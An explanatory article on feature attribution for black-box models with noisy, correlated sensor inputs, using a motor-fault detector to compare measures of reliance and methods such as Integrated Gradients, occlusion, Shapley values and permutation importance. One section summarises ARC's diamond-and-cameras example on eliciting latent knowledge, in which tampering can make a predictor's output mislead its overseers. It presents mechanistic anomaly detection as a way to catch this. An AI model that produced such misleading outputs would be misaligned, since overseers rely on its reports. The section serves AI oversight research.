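# Can feature attribution show which inputs a black-box model relies on? The problem of unequal sensor noise

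## Black-box models, sensor inputs and attribution scores

Feature attribution is a set of machine learning techniques that give each input of a trained model a score, meant to show how much that input matters to the model's output. People use these techniques to check models whose inner workings they cannot read. Inputs from physical sensors make this harder because every reading contains some error, some sensors have larger errors than others, and the errors of different sensors are often correlated.

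A machine-fault detector is a convenient example. *Vibration, acoustic, temperature, and motor current dataset of rotating machine* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a test rig in South Korea on which a three-horsepower motor turns a shaft held by two bearing housings. Four accelerometers record vibration, in two directions at each housing. Two thermocouples record temperature, three clamps record the current in the motor's three phases, and a nearby microphone records sound. The team ran the rig in good order, then with cracked bearings, misaligned shafts and unbalanced rotors, and published the recordings. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on some of them in *A Multi-Sensor Fusion and CWT-CNN-BiLSTM-Based Approach for Small-Sample Fault Diagnosis*. The fullest version of the network takes four vibration signals, one current signal and two temperature signals,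 cuts them into windows of 1,024 readings each (40 milliseconds, or about two turns of the shaft), and classifies each window as healthy or as one of nine faults.

If such a detector at a plant reports a cracked outer ring, the engineer on duty would like to know which sensors the model relied on before stopping the line. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, a review by Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026), reports that maintenance staff usually want to know which signs a model relies on and whether those signs fit the physics of the fault. The engineer would be reassured if the model relied on an accelerometer next to the bearing, but worried if it relied on the thermocouples. Jung and colleagues recorded each fault at a given load for only 60 seconds, so a network could conceivably learn to identify faults from how warm the rig was during each recording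 instead of from the effects of a crack.

At their recommended image size, Li and colleagues report 96.55% accuracy with one vibration signal, 99.10% with four, 99.90% with four plus current, 99.80% with four plus temperature, and 99.38% with all seven. Each figure comes from a different detector trained on its own set of signals, so the comparison helps someone decide which sensors to buy but doesn't show which signals the seven-signal detector relies on. The accuracies are also probably too high, because neighbouring windows overlap by half and the team shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets. A test window can therefore share half its readings with a window the network trained on.

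### Black boxes, queries and gradients

Rudin (2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A model may be too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or it may be proprietary, so that outsiders cannot inspect it even if it is simple. Her example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. A plant that buys its fault detector from a vendor may well face both problems.

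An outsider's options depend on their access to the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and gradients. Grey-box access lies in between. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box investigators are typically the model's owners, while black-box investigators are typically outside regulators or incident teams called in afterwards.

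A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves by a very small amount while the others stay fixed. If the output is the probability of a cracked outer ring, a slope of 0.02 for some reading means that raising the reading by a tenth of a unit raises the probability by roughly 0.002. Someone with the network's weights can compute all the slopes for a window in a single backward pass, but someone who can only query the network has to nudge the readings one at a time. A window of seven signals with 1,024 readings each has 7,168 readings, so this takes 7,169 queries, including one for the unaltered window. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box techniques can attribute a decision to input features only by modifying inputs and analysing how outputs change, while white-box access adds gradient-based techniques.

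Some models have no usable gradient, even for someone with full access to them. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) leaves gradient-based attribution out of its experiments because the method cannot work with two of its classifiers, Hydra and MultiRocket. A decision tree's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which inputs the tree relies on.

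Casper and colleagues classify access to the training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to documentation and source code. This access matters a good deal for sensor models, because one cannot tell from queries or gradients how noisy the training recordings were.

### Features, channels and targets

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A model is a function *f* that takes a list of numbers *x*₁, …, *x*_q, called features, and returns a prediction. The target *y* is the quantity the prediction should match, here the true state of the machine. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions come close to the target on examples where the target is known.

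A feature attribution gives each feature *x*ᵢ a score *e*ᵢ. The attribution is global if the scores depend only on the model, so the detector has a single list of scores. It is local if the scores also depend on the input, so each window has its own list. The engineer with the stopped line is asking a local question, about this alarm. A manager who wonders whether the plant could do without thermocouples on its next fifty motors is asking a global one. A good answer to one of these questions may be a poor answer to the other.

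Both of them are asking about sensors, but attribution methods score features. A channel is the stream of readings from one sensor, and it can supply very many features. In *Multi-Source Diagnosis of Bearing Faults Using Interpretable Boosted Trees*, Fernández-Temprano, Astorgano-Antón and colleagues (2026) investigated whether current, vibration or sound contributes most to diagnosing bearing faults in a motor. They computed the same 13 summary statistics for the sound signal, each of the three axes of vibration and each phase of the current. For each current phase they also computed 968 frequency measurements (4 fault types × 11 harmonics × 22 sidebands; the paper prints 969). One phase of current therefore supplies 981 features, while the microphone supplies 13. Adding up the scores within each channel gives current far more terms in its sum, whereas looking for the single highest score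 may make current look weak only because its contribution is divided among many features.

For a model that reads raw signals, the attribution scores form a table. *TIMING* (2025), a paper on time-series attribution, writes them as a matrix with one entry for every time step and channel. For the seven sensor signals in the example, the table would have 1,024 rows and 7 columns. The entries may be signed, positive where a reading pushed the chosen output up and negative where it pushed it down, or the method may report only their size. This choice affects the answer to the engineer's question, because a channel with scores of +0.3 and −0.3 has a total of 0 if the signs are kept and 0.6 if they are dropped.

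Li and colleagues' network takes an image as input instead of the sensor readings themselves. A wavelet transform (a calculation that shows which frequencies are present at which moments) first turns the joined signals into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in three colour layers. The network's features are those 12,288 pixel values, so anyone who wants scores for sensors has to trace the pixels back to the signals they came from.

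None of this yet establishes what a high score means. Tang and colleagues advise reading scores as "model-relative evidence of feature reliance". This advice is sensible but limited, because "reliance" has several senses, and a score may or may not match any given one.

### Readings that repeat one another

The large number of features is a problem because sensor readings seldom carry separate information. A bearing does not warm up noticeably in 40 milliseconds, so the 1,024 temperature readings in a window are nearly identical. Vibration readings vary much more, but successive readings still follow the same swing of the shaft.

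Different sensors can also carry the same information. Two accelerometers on one housing pick up the same impacts from a crack. In a motor without a neutral wire, the three phase currents sum to zero, so any two determine the third. Li and colleagues note that sensors of one type at different places can capture redundant information, while sensors of different types can complement each other. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of tracing alarms in monitoring systems to their source, treats dependencies over time and between sensors as the main obstacle to explaining the alarms, because many attribution techniques change one input as if it were independent of the rest. If two sensors duplicate each other exactly, a model could use either one or any blend of the two and make the same predictions on all the data collected.

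### Noise, in numbers

Noise is the part of a reading that does not come from what the reading is supposed to reveal. Some of it is electrical error inside the sensor, and some is a real event that is measured accurately but is irrelevant, such as the sound of a brake when the goal is to detect bearing faults. Jung and colleagues used their microphone only when the motor ran without load, because the brake that supplies the load is air-cooled and its sound would have drowned out the bearing's.

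Imagine three thermometers, A, B and C, in a bath at exactly 50 °C. Each takes four readings, and the table gives the error of each reading in tenths of a degree.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | +1 | +3 | +7 |
| Second reading | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Third reading | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Fourth reading | −1 | −3 | −7 |
| Noise variance | 1 | 9 | 25 |

When the errors average to zero, the noise variance is the average of the squared errors. For C it is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49) / 4 = 25. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is the typical size of an error. It is 1 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, so the thermometers are unequally noisy.

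To see whether two errors move together, multiply them reading by reading and average the products. The result is their covariance. For A and B it is (3 − 3 − 3 + 3) / 4 = 0. Knowing that A reads too high gives no hint about B, and noise of this kind is independent. For A and C the covariance is (7 + 1 + 1 + 7) / 4 = 4. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 1 and 5, turns it into a correlation of 0.8, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Whenever A reads high, so does C. This is correlated noise, and in practice it tends to come from a shared cause such as a common power supply, a draught, or a pump on the same floor that shakes every accelerometer in the room. The variances and covariances of all the features together form a table that statisticians call the noise covariance. (Independent noise always has zero correlation. The converse can fail, but not in this example.)

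Noise can also be correlated over time. Engineers often test detectors by adding white noise, in which the error at one moment is unrelated to the error at the next. Li and colleagues did this, but caution that real plants also have bursts of noise from electrical switching, irregular noise from unstable loads, and sensors that drift after long exposure to heat.

### Unequal sensors, and sensors that age

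Noise levels are unlikely to be equal even within a single device. *Design and Characterization of a Wearable Inertial Measurement Unit* reports that the three-axis gyroscope in a small motion sensor had a noise density about five times the manufacturer's datasheet figure on two axes and a little under twice that figure on the third. The gap can be wider between types of sensor. Fernández-Temprano and colleagues explain that, in bearing diagnosis, acoustic methods are more sensitive to noise, and that the trace a bearing fault leaves in the motor current is so faint that noise may hide it.

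Sensor noise can also change after installation. *Sensor-Informed Probabilistic Bridge Reliability Analysis*, a review of bridge monitoring, distinguishes bias, a constant offset from the true value, from drift, an offset that grows as the sensor ages. Averaging many readings reduces random noise but not bias or drift. On one pedestrian bridge that the review cites, drift made up nearly 75% of the identified accelerometer faults. Ageing can also change what a sensor responds to. *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability*, on air-quality sensors in New York City, describes a nitrogen dioxide sensor with a built-in filter against ozone. As the filter wears out, the sensor responds increasingly to both gases, so its readings reflect a mixture of the two and its errors start to follow the ozone level. Other sensors degrade less. *Aerosol Measurement Degradation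 in Low-Cost Particle Sensors* found that precision and accuracy declined gradually over months of continuous use, but too little to matter for most practical purposes.

Sensor ageing is one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or explained on and the data it is later used on. *Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning* reports that after 60 days of ageing, the sensors in a gas-detecting array had higher resting resistances and weaker responses. The model could still tell whether a target gas was present, with an F1-score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) of 94.83%, but its score for identifying which gas it was was only 53.59%. Shift can also arise with perfect sensors. For example, a detector trained on an unloaded motor receives different vibrations once the motor is under load.

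### Three places where noise enters

Noise can affect an attribution score through the model's training data, the perturbations an attribution method applies, and the data the model receives after deployment.

The model is trained on noisy readings, so the noise helps determine its weights. If the same motor had carried a quieter accelerometer during the original recordings, training would have produced a different detector. Even an exact attribution score describes the trained function, which the noise helped shape.

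Many attribution methods perturb the inputs and observe the change in output. Some do this at random, such as the widely used LIME, which "generates noise around *x*", as Fernández-Temprano and colleagues put it. The analyst has to decide how large the perturbations are on each channel. A jump of one unit between successive readings is ordinary on an accelerometer, where it means 1 g, but on a thermocouple it means that a steel housing warmed by a degree in 39 millionths of a second, and the model was never trained on an example of that. The analyst's artificial noise may differ from the sensor's real noise in size or correlation, and the scores can depend on the artificial noise even when people are considering only the real noise.

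After deployment, the sensor readings may change even if the model and the attribution method stay fixed. If the thermocouple's score rises gradually over two years, the bearing may be running hotter, the thermocouple may have drifted, or the plant may have moved the motor closer to a furnace.

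## What it means for a model to rely on an input

A rising score for a thermocouple would be hard to interpret even if the sensor were perfect, because people mean different things when they say a model relies on an input. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, remarks that variable importance "is not very well defined as a concept", even for a simple linear model. At least four meanings are in common use, each with an exact definition, and a feature can be important under one and irrelevant under another.

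### Four senses of reliance

In the most literal sense, a model relies on a feature if it is sensitive to it, meaning that changing the feature while holding all the others fixed can change the output. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, measure sensitivity as the largest difference |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the largest difference is zero, the model ignores the feature everywhere. They also define a local version of this condition, in which the output stays constant around one input, and a pointwise version, in which the slope at that input is zero. The slope can be zero at one input even if the model is sensitive to the feature elsewhere. For example, a detector that trips whenever a housing passes 90 °C has a slope of zero at 40 °C.

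Sensitivity doesn't account for which values actually occur, but a second measure, which we can call the typical effect, does. It is the average squared change in the model's output when a feature's value in one real example is replaced with its value from another, E[(f(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ) − f(X))²]. Here E means an average over the data, X′ⱼ is the replacement value, and X₋ⱼ stands for the other features. The formula doesn't include the target, so the typical effect doesn't show whether the feature makes the predictions better or worse.

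Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, bring the target in. Their "model reliance" starts from a loss L, a number that grows with the gap between prediction and target, such as the squared error. Write X₁ for the feature (or group of features) of interest and X₂ for the rest, and draw two examples, a and b, independently:

- e_orig = E[L(f, (Y, X₁, X₂))], the average loss on untouched examples
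- e_switch = E[L(f, (Yᵇ, X₁ᵃ, X₂ᵇ))], the average loss when b keeps its own target and other features but takes X₁ from a
- MR = e_switch / e_orig

The switch keeps the overall spread of X₁ but destroys its information about the target. A model reliance of 1 means the loss doesn't change, and 2 means it doubles. Values can also fall below 1. Suppose a model outputs a sensor's reading unchanged, and somebody has since mounted the sensor backwards, so the reading is minus the target. If the target averages zero, the squared error averages four times the target's variance. Switching cuts it to twice the variance, so model reliance is 0.5.

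Fisher and colleagues estimate e_switch from n examples by averaging over all n(n − 1) pairings of different examples. The older permutation importance method shuffles the feature's column once and measures the rise in error. Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as the ratio e_switch / e_orig, but note that it could also be the difference e_switch − e_orig. The choice matters for accurate models. A detector whose error rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1% has a ratio of 11, while one whose error rate rises from 10% to 11% has a ratio of 1.1, though both make one extra mistake per hundred windows.

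Typical effect and model reliance can differ on real data. Loecher trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to predict who survived the Titanic, and included each passenger's ID number alongside age, sex and class. SHAP, a common method that divides each prediction among the features, attributed part of the predictions to the ID, but permutation importance, computed for each tree on passengers left out of its training, did not show the ID to be important. The trees had probably memorised particular passengers, so the ID affected the output without improving predictions for new passengers.

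The last of the four senses is necessity, measured by retraining the model without the feature and seeing how much worse it does. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the error of the retrained model minus the error of the original, called leave-one-covariate-out importance. Fisher and colleagues call it "algorithm reliance", because it compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

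Li and colleagues measured necessity when they compared detectors trained on different sets of signals. Accuracy was slightly higher without the two temperature signals, so temperature was unnecessary and perhaps a slight hindrance.

Whether a feature is necessary also depends on the kind of model one retrains. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, one feature is x₁, another is its square, and the target equals the square. The squared feature adds no information to x₁, so a flexible model could predict the target from x₁ alone. A linear model can't square its inputs, so it can't predict the target accurately without the squared feature.

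The four definitions differ in how a feature is removed and what is measured afterwards. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes these as two of the three choices that specify any removal-based explanation. The third is how to summarise the results.

### Association with the target

People often mistake a fifth notion, association with the target, for reliance. A feature is associated with the target if knowing its value changes the probabilities of the target's values. It is conditionally associated if this is still true for someone who already knows all the other features. Neither definition involves a model. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. She may ask which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or whether measuring a particular one is necessary for the best possible predictions, which is a question of conditional association.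 *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing importance scores, warns that scores based on loss are not equivalent to general measures of statistical dependence.

A model can rely completely on a feature that has no association with the target. Think of a staircase light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, then the upper switch alone gives no clue about the light. A model that computes the rule correctly nevertheless relies on the upper switch in all four senses. Flipping that switch flips the output, half of all swaps between examples change the output, shuffling makes half the predictions wrong, and no model retrained without it can beat a coin toss. (The rule is the "exclusive or" that Ewald and colleagues use for the same purpose.)

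A model can also rely on an input that has no causal influence on the target. A crack in a bearing changes an accelerometer's readings, but tapping the accelerometer doesn't crack the bearing. As Haufe and colleagues point out, changing an input may alter the model's output without changing the real target.

### Identical sensors, stuck sensors and paired alarms

Three awkward arrangements of sensors pull these notions apart. The table also includes the staircase switch.

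| Feature | Sensitivity | Typical effect | Model reliance | Necessity | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, where f = x₁ and x₂ is identical to x₁ | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| x₂ in the same model | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Sensor stuck at one value in the data | yes | no | no | no | no |
| One of two alarms joined by OR | yes, but not when both are on | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One staircase switch | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

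Suppose two accelerometers always give the same reading, which has mean 0 and variance 4, and the target is this reading plus an unpredictable error with variance 1. The trained model is f = x₁, so its mean squared error is 1. Switching x₁ raises the mean squared error to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, which gives a model reliance of 9, while switching x₂ does not change the error. But the plant could remove the first accelerometer, retrain the model on the second and lose no accuracy.

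Any mixture f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ would have predicted just as well. The error after switching x₁ would then be 8a² + 1, so model reliance on x₁ is 3 for a = 0.5 and 33 for a = 2. Fisher and colleagues therefore report a range, which they call model class reliance. It runs from the lowest to the highest model reliance among all models of a chosen type whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's. For the two accelerometers, the range is 1 to 9 among linear models that have no negative weights and match the best error. A model with a reliance of 1 ignores the first accelerometer, so the recordings alone don't show whether a good model uses it.

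Near-duplicate features also make reliance hard to measure in practice. Raskutti and colleagues simulated 18 features. Three nearly identical pairs determined the target, and the other twelve features were irrelevant. Permutation importance gave high scores to both members of each pair. Leave-one-out scores for these six features were so low that they were hard to distinguish from those of the irrelevant features, because the model could always use the other member of the pair. Removing duplicates as a group avoids this problem, but requires knowing which features duplicate each other.

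Identical sensors also cause a problem for the typical effect, which can be positive even when the model's output never varies on real data. Ewald and colleagues consider a model that computes x₁ − x₂ from two identical features, and a target unrelated to both. The features and the target each have a variance of 1. On real data the model always outputs zero. Shuffling x₁ breaks the cancellation, which raises the squared error from 1 to 3 and gives a typical effect of 2.

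Conditional replacement instead lets the other features change with x₁ as they do in the data, whereas marginal replacement ignores them. However, conditional replacement can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Scores that accounted for correlations between features gave credit to body mass index, even though the model had no access to it.

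Suppose that a faulty connector held a thermocouple at 20 °C throughout the recordings, and that the trained model contains the term 5(x₂ − 20). Switching replaces one 20 with another, so the typical effect is zero and model reliance is exactly 1. Because the input is constant, retraining without it would not increase the error. But when a technician repairs the connector and the thermocouple reads 60 °C, the model's output rises by 200.

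Someone could have detected the problem only by measuring sensitivity at temperatures that the recordings didn't contain. The recordings don't determine the value 5. Engineers often subtract each channel's average before training a neural network, which makes a stuck channel zero throughout. Ordinary gradient training then never adjusts the weights attached to that channel, so they keep their random starting values unless the procedure also shrinks weights. Sensitivity has the opposite weakness. It covers every value one is willing to try, so the largest difference in output may come from a combination of readings that no working machine could produce.

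In the case of the two alarms, the model outputs 1 if alarm A or alarm B is on. When both are on, turning off A alone changes nothing, and neither does turning off B alone. An engineer who tests one feature at a time would conclude that the output depends on neither, but turning off both changes it to 0. The difficulty is confined to this local question. If each alarm is on half the time, independently, and the target follows the same rule, shuffling A makes a quarter of the predictions wrong, and so does retraining without A. (The original error here is zero, so Fisher's ratio is undefined and one has to use the difference.)

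### Auditors, engineers and scientists

An auditor who checks whether a lender's model uses a forbidden attribute is asking about sensitivity, and so is a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues argue that scores for such people should be "true to the model", and they tested this on a model of loan defaults. They set each applicant's features to their average values one by one, starting with the highest-scoring feature, and the predicted risk fell much faster with scores that ignore correlations. This is weak evidence, because for a linear model those scores measure almost exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average. Sensitivity alone is also not enough for an auditor, because a model that ignores race may still produce outputs that are associated with race through correlated features. Raskutti and colleagues note that demographic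 parity, a common fairness criterion, requires no association between the attribute and the output.

Some auditors cannot query the model. Fisher and colleagues faced this with COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting rearrest. They fitted a flexible class of models to its published scores and computed model class reliance for race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. Their conclusion holds only if at least one accurate model in their class relies on those variables to the same degree as COMPAS does.

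The engineer needs different measures for different questions. She can use necessity to decide whether to buy a sensor for the next motor. Model reliance estimates how much accuracy she would lose if an installed sensor began to emit readings unrelated to the machine, and it helps her identify which quantities she must measure precisely. For a sensor that sticks or drifts out of its usual range, she needs to test the model's sensitivity at the values the sensor might reach.

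A scientist may want to know which inputs are associated with the target, whether or not the model relies on them. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Scores that spread credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than scores that credited only the genes in the model. Inferring association from reliance takes further assumptions. Ewald and colleagues show that a non-zero permutation importance implies association if the feature is independent of the other features once the target is known. Sensors with correlated noise violate this condition. Necessity is safer, because a non-zero score implies conditional association if both the original and the retrained model are the best possible.

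### The diamond and the cameras

A correct account of which inputs a model relies on may still leave out why they matter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, gives a well-known example. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model holds but does not output.) It describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC calls this the normal reason. A robber could produce the same pictures by swapping in a fake between two frames or by tampering with the cameras.

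The same problem arises for a simpler model that takes the pictures as input and classifies the diamond as safe or unsafe. If the tampering is perfect, the pixels are the same whether or not the diamond is safe. A local attribution depends only on the model, the input and any reference data the method uses, so identical pixels get identical scores. A "safe" output therefore depends on the same cameras to the same degree, whether it is true or false. A milder version of this can occur in a plant, where a loose accelerometer may vibrate much like one next to a cracked bearing, and the detector would rely on it either way.

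ARC's own setting gives more to examine, because a model that predicts the robbery as well as the pictures may reach its prediction through a different internal mechanism. ARC proposes to explain, in terms of the model's weights, why it predicts a stable diamond on trusted data, and then to test whether that explanation also covers a new prediction. Listing the parts involved would not be enough, since ARC expects that two behaviours may involve the same parts of a model through different mechanisms. In one of its examples, which resembles the paired alarms, a language model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, and the answer may stem from either proposition. When ARC made this proposal, it had no adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible.

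## How attribution scores are computed

Common attribution methods calculate slopes, or change some inputs and record what happens to the output. They are less ambitious than ARC's proposal because they leave the mechanism in between unexplained. They differ in which changes they make and how they combine the results. Below, f(x) is the output of interest, such as the detector's probability of a cracked outer ring, and the computing requirements are for the window of seven signals with 7,168 readings.

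### Slopes and paths

The plain gradient gives feature i the score ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output at the window in question. The scores measure sensitivity, but only to very small changes at one input. (A variant called SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input.)

Slopes are hard to compare across channels because an accelerometer's slope is per g and a thermocouple's is per degree. Converting the thermocouple from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and adjusting the model to match, divides its slope by 1.8 without changing any prediction. One remedy is to multiply each slope by its input, which gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The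 second has a much higher slope, but if the investor put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 100. Multiplying by the input doesn't fully solve the problem for thermocouples, because the product still depends on where the temperature scale has its zero.

Integrated Gradients makes the zero explicit. The analyst picks a baseline x̄, and feature i gets the score

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

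In practice, software takes evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input and computes the gradient at each one. For each feature, it averages the gradients and multiplies the result by the feature's change from baseline to input. With 50 points this takes 50 backward passes, however many features there are. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, measured a time of about 165 milliseconds per picture on a standard image classifier. An outsider who had to estimate every gradient by nudging the inputs would need about 358,000 queries.

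Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores sum to the output difference f(x) − f(x̄). At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of each feature's slope times its speed, so adding these contributions over the whole line gives the total change. The plain gradient isn't complete, and neither is gradient times input in general. Completeness makes scores easy to read as shares of a prediction, but there are proven limits to what complete scores can show.

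The shares always describe a contrast with the baseline. Ancona and colleagues note that people often choose zero as the baseline. Zero means stillness on a raw accelerometer signal, but on a raw Celsius signal it means the housing is at the freezing point of water. If the engineer has first subtracted each channel's average, zero means an average reading, which is usually a more sensible baseline for a faulty machine.

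The scores also depend on the path between the two points. Murphy and Shrestha took a function of two inputs with a single bump and moved the bump around a circle while explaining the output at the point (1, 1). The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline, even though it stayed far from the point being explained. For the motor, the points halfway along the line are windows with half the vibration and half the temperature rise, and the network's response to these fictitious windows counts as much toward the scores as its response to the real one. Murphy and Shrestha propose a path through gradually narrowing distributions of inputs instead of through single inputs. This reduced the effect but did not remove it, and it took about seven times as long on the image classifier.

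### Removing features

Occlusion replaces one feature with a baseline value and records the drop in output, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = x̄ᵢ). It measures sensitivity only to that replacement. The method requires only queries to the model, and the window takes 7,169 of them. This is slow for large networks, and Ancona and colleagues cite a perturbation method that could take hours for a single image.

Occlusion also misses effects that appear only when several features change together. *Look at the Variance!* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face, where hiding one eye or the mouth may barely affect the prediction, but hiding both changes it a lot. The paired alarms are an extreme case, because occlusion gives each a score of zero when both are on.

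Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination. Write N for the set of all d features and v(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in S have their actual values. Then

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. If the features are added one at a time, the Shapley value of feature i is therefore the change in output when i is added, averaged over all orders. Within each order the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅), so Shapley values are complete too. For the alarms, with "off" as the baseline, whichever alarm is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½.

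An exact calculation for the window would require evaluating 2⁷¹⁶⁸ subsets, so SHAP software and similar packages approximate the values. In their tests, Zhu and Apley (2025, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*) used one such package, which by default makes 200 queries per feature, or 1.4 million for one window. It doesn't require gradients, but it does need example data to fill in the missing features. The scores therefore depend on both the model's sensitivity and this example data.

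To score the features of one input, LIME switches random sets of them on and off, queries the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The slopes of that function are the scores, and they measure average sensitivity in a neighbourhood whose size the analyst chooses. Fitting 7,168 separate slopes takes at least 7,169 queries without further assumptions. As Fel and colleagues explain, LIME makes images manageable by switching whole patches of pixels. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, uses the same kind of fit but weights the altered copies so that the slopes estimate Shapley values.

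Quantitative input influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick introduced in 2016, is a closely related method. The analyst chooses a quantity of interest, such as one person's score or the gap between two groups' approval rates. An input's influence is the change in that quantity when the analyst replaces the input's values with independent random draws from its own distribution. The analyst can also measure the influence of a set of inputs and use Shapley values to divide it among them. The method requires data and the ability to query the model, but not access to the model's weights.

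Influence functions trace a prediction to training examples instead of input features. They estimate how the prediction would change if a given example had counted for slightly more or less in training, which requires the model's weights, its gradients and the training data. An engineer could use one to find which training recordings pushed the detector towards "cracked outer ring", but it wouldn't give her a score for any sensor in the current window.

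### One function, four sets of scores

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ + x₂²·x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The output is 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The slopes are 1, 2x₂x₃ and x₂², which equal 1, 2 and 1 at this input. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.01 raises the output by 0.0201, about twice the change in x₂. The gradient is therefore correct for someone who expects small fluctuations in the readings.

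Occlusion is correct if we expect one sensor to drop to zero while the others keep working. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1. Setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero removes the whole second term, which also lowers the output by 1. The scores sum to 3 because occlusion counts the second term twice, once for x₂ and once for x₃.

Integrated Gradients raises all three features together, so at step α each equals α. The slope for x₂ is then 2α², which averages 2/3 as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope for x₃ is α², which averages 1/3. x₂ gets twice the credit because it is squared in the product, so a given percentage rise in x₂ moves the product about twice as much as the same rise in x₃.

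The square doesn't affect the Shapley values, because each feature changes directly from 0 to 1. The term x₂²·x₃ is 0 until both features have been set to 1, and then it is 1. Each feature is the later of the two to be set in half the orders, so they share the credit equally. LIME's fitted slopes are also 1, ½ and ½ if it uses every on-off combination once with equal weights. But the fitted line has an intercept of −¼, so it predicts 1.75 at the input instead of 2.

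Every calculation in the table is correct, but x₂ ranks first with the gradient, second with Integrated Gradients, and ties with x₃ in the other two rows. A claim such as "the model relies mostly on x₂" cannot be checked until someone specifies which input change they mean.

### Scores for a whole data set

Permutation importance measures model reliance and requires both model queries and the true targets. For 1,000 windows and five shuffles per feature, the detector would have to make about 36 million predictions.

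Sobol indices, which come from the study of computer simulations, divide the variance of the model's output among the features. They don't use the target. The first-order index of feature i is Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f), the share of the variance that the feature explains alone. The total index, E[Var(f | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(f), also includes every interaction involving the feature.

If each feature in the same function is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance of x₁ is 4/16 and that of the product is 3/16, so the total is 7/16. The first-order indices of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 4/7, 1/7 and 1/7. The remaining 1/7 comes from the interaction between x₂ and x₃ and counts towards the total index of both. Their total indices are therefore 2/7 each, and the total indices of all three features sum to 8/7.

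For independent features, the total index before dividing by Var(f) is half the typical effect from the previous section. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, link this undivided index to permutation importance. If a model predicts perfectly and the loss is the squared error, its permutation importance is twice the undivided index, and so equals the typical effect. If the model is imperfect, permutation importance and the typical effect can differ, as they did for the passenger IDs in the Titanic example.

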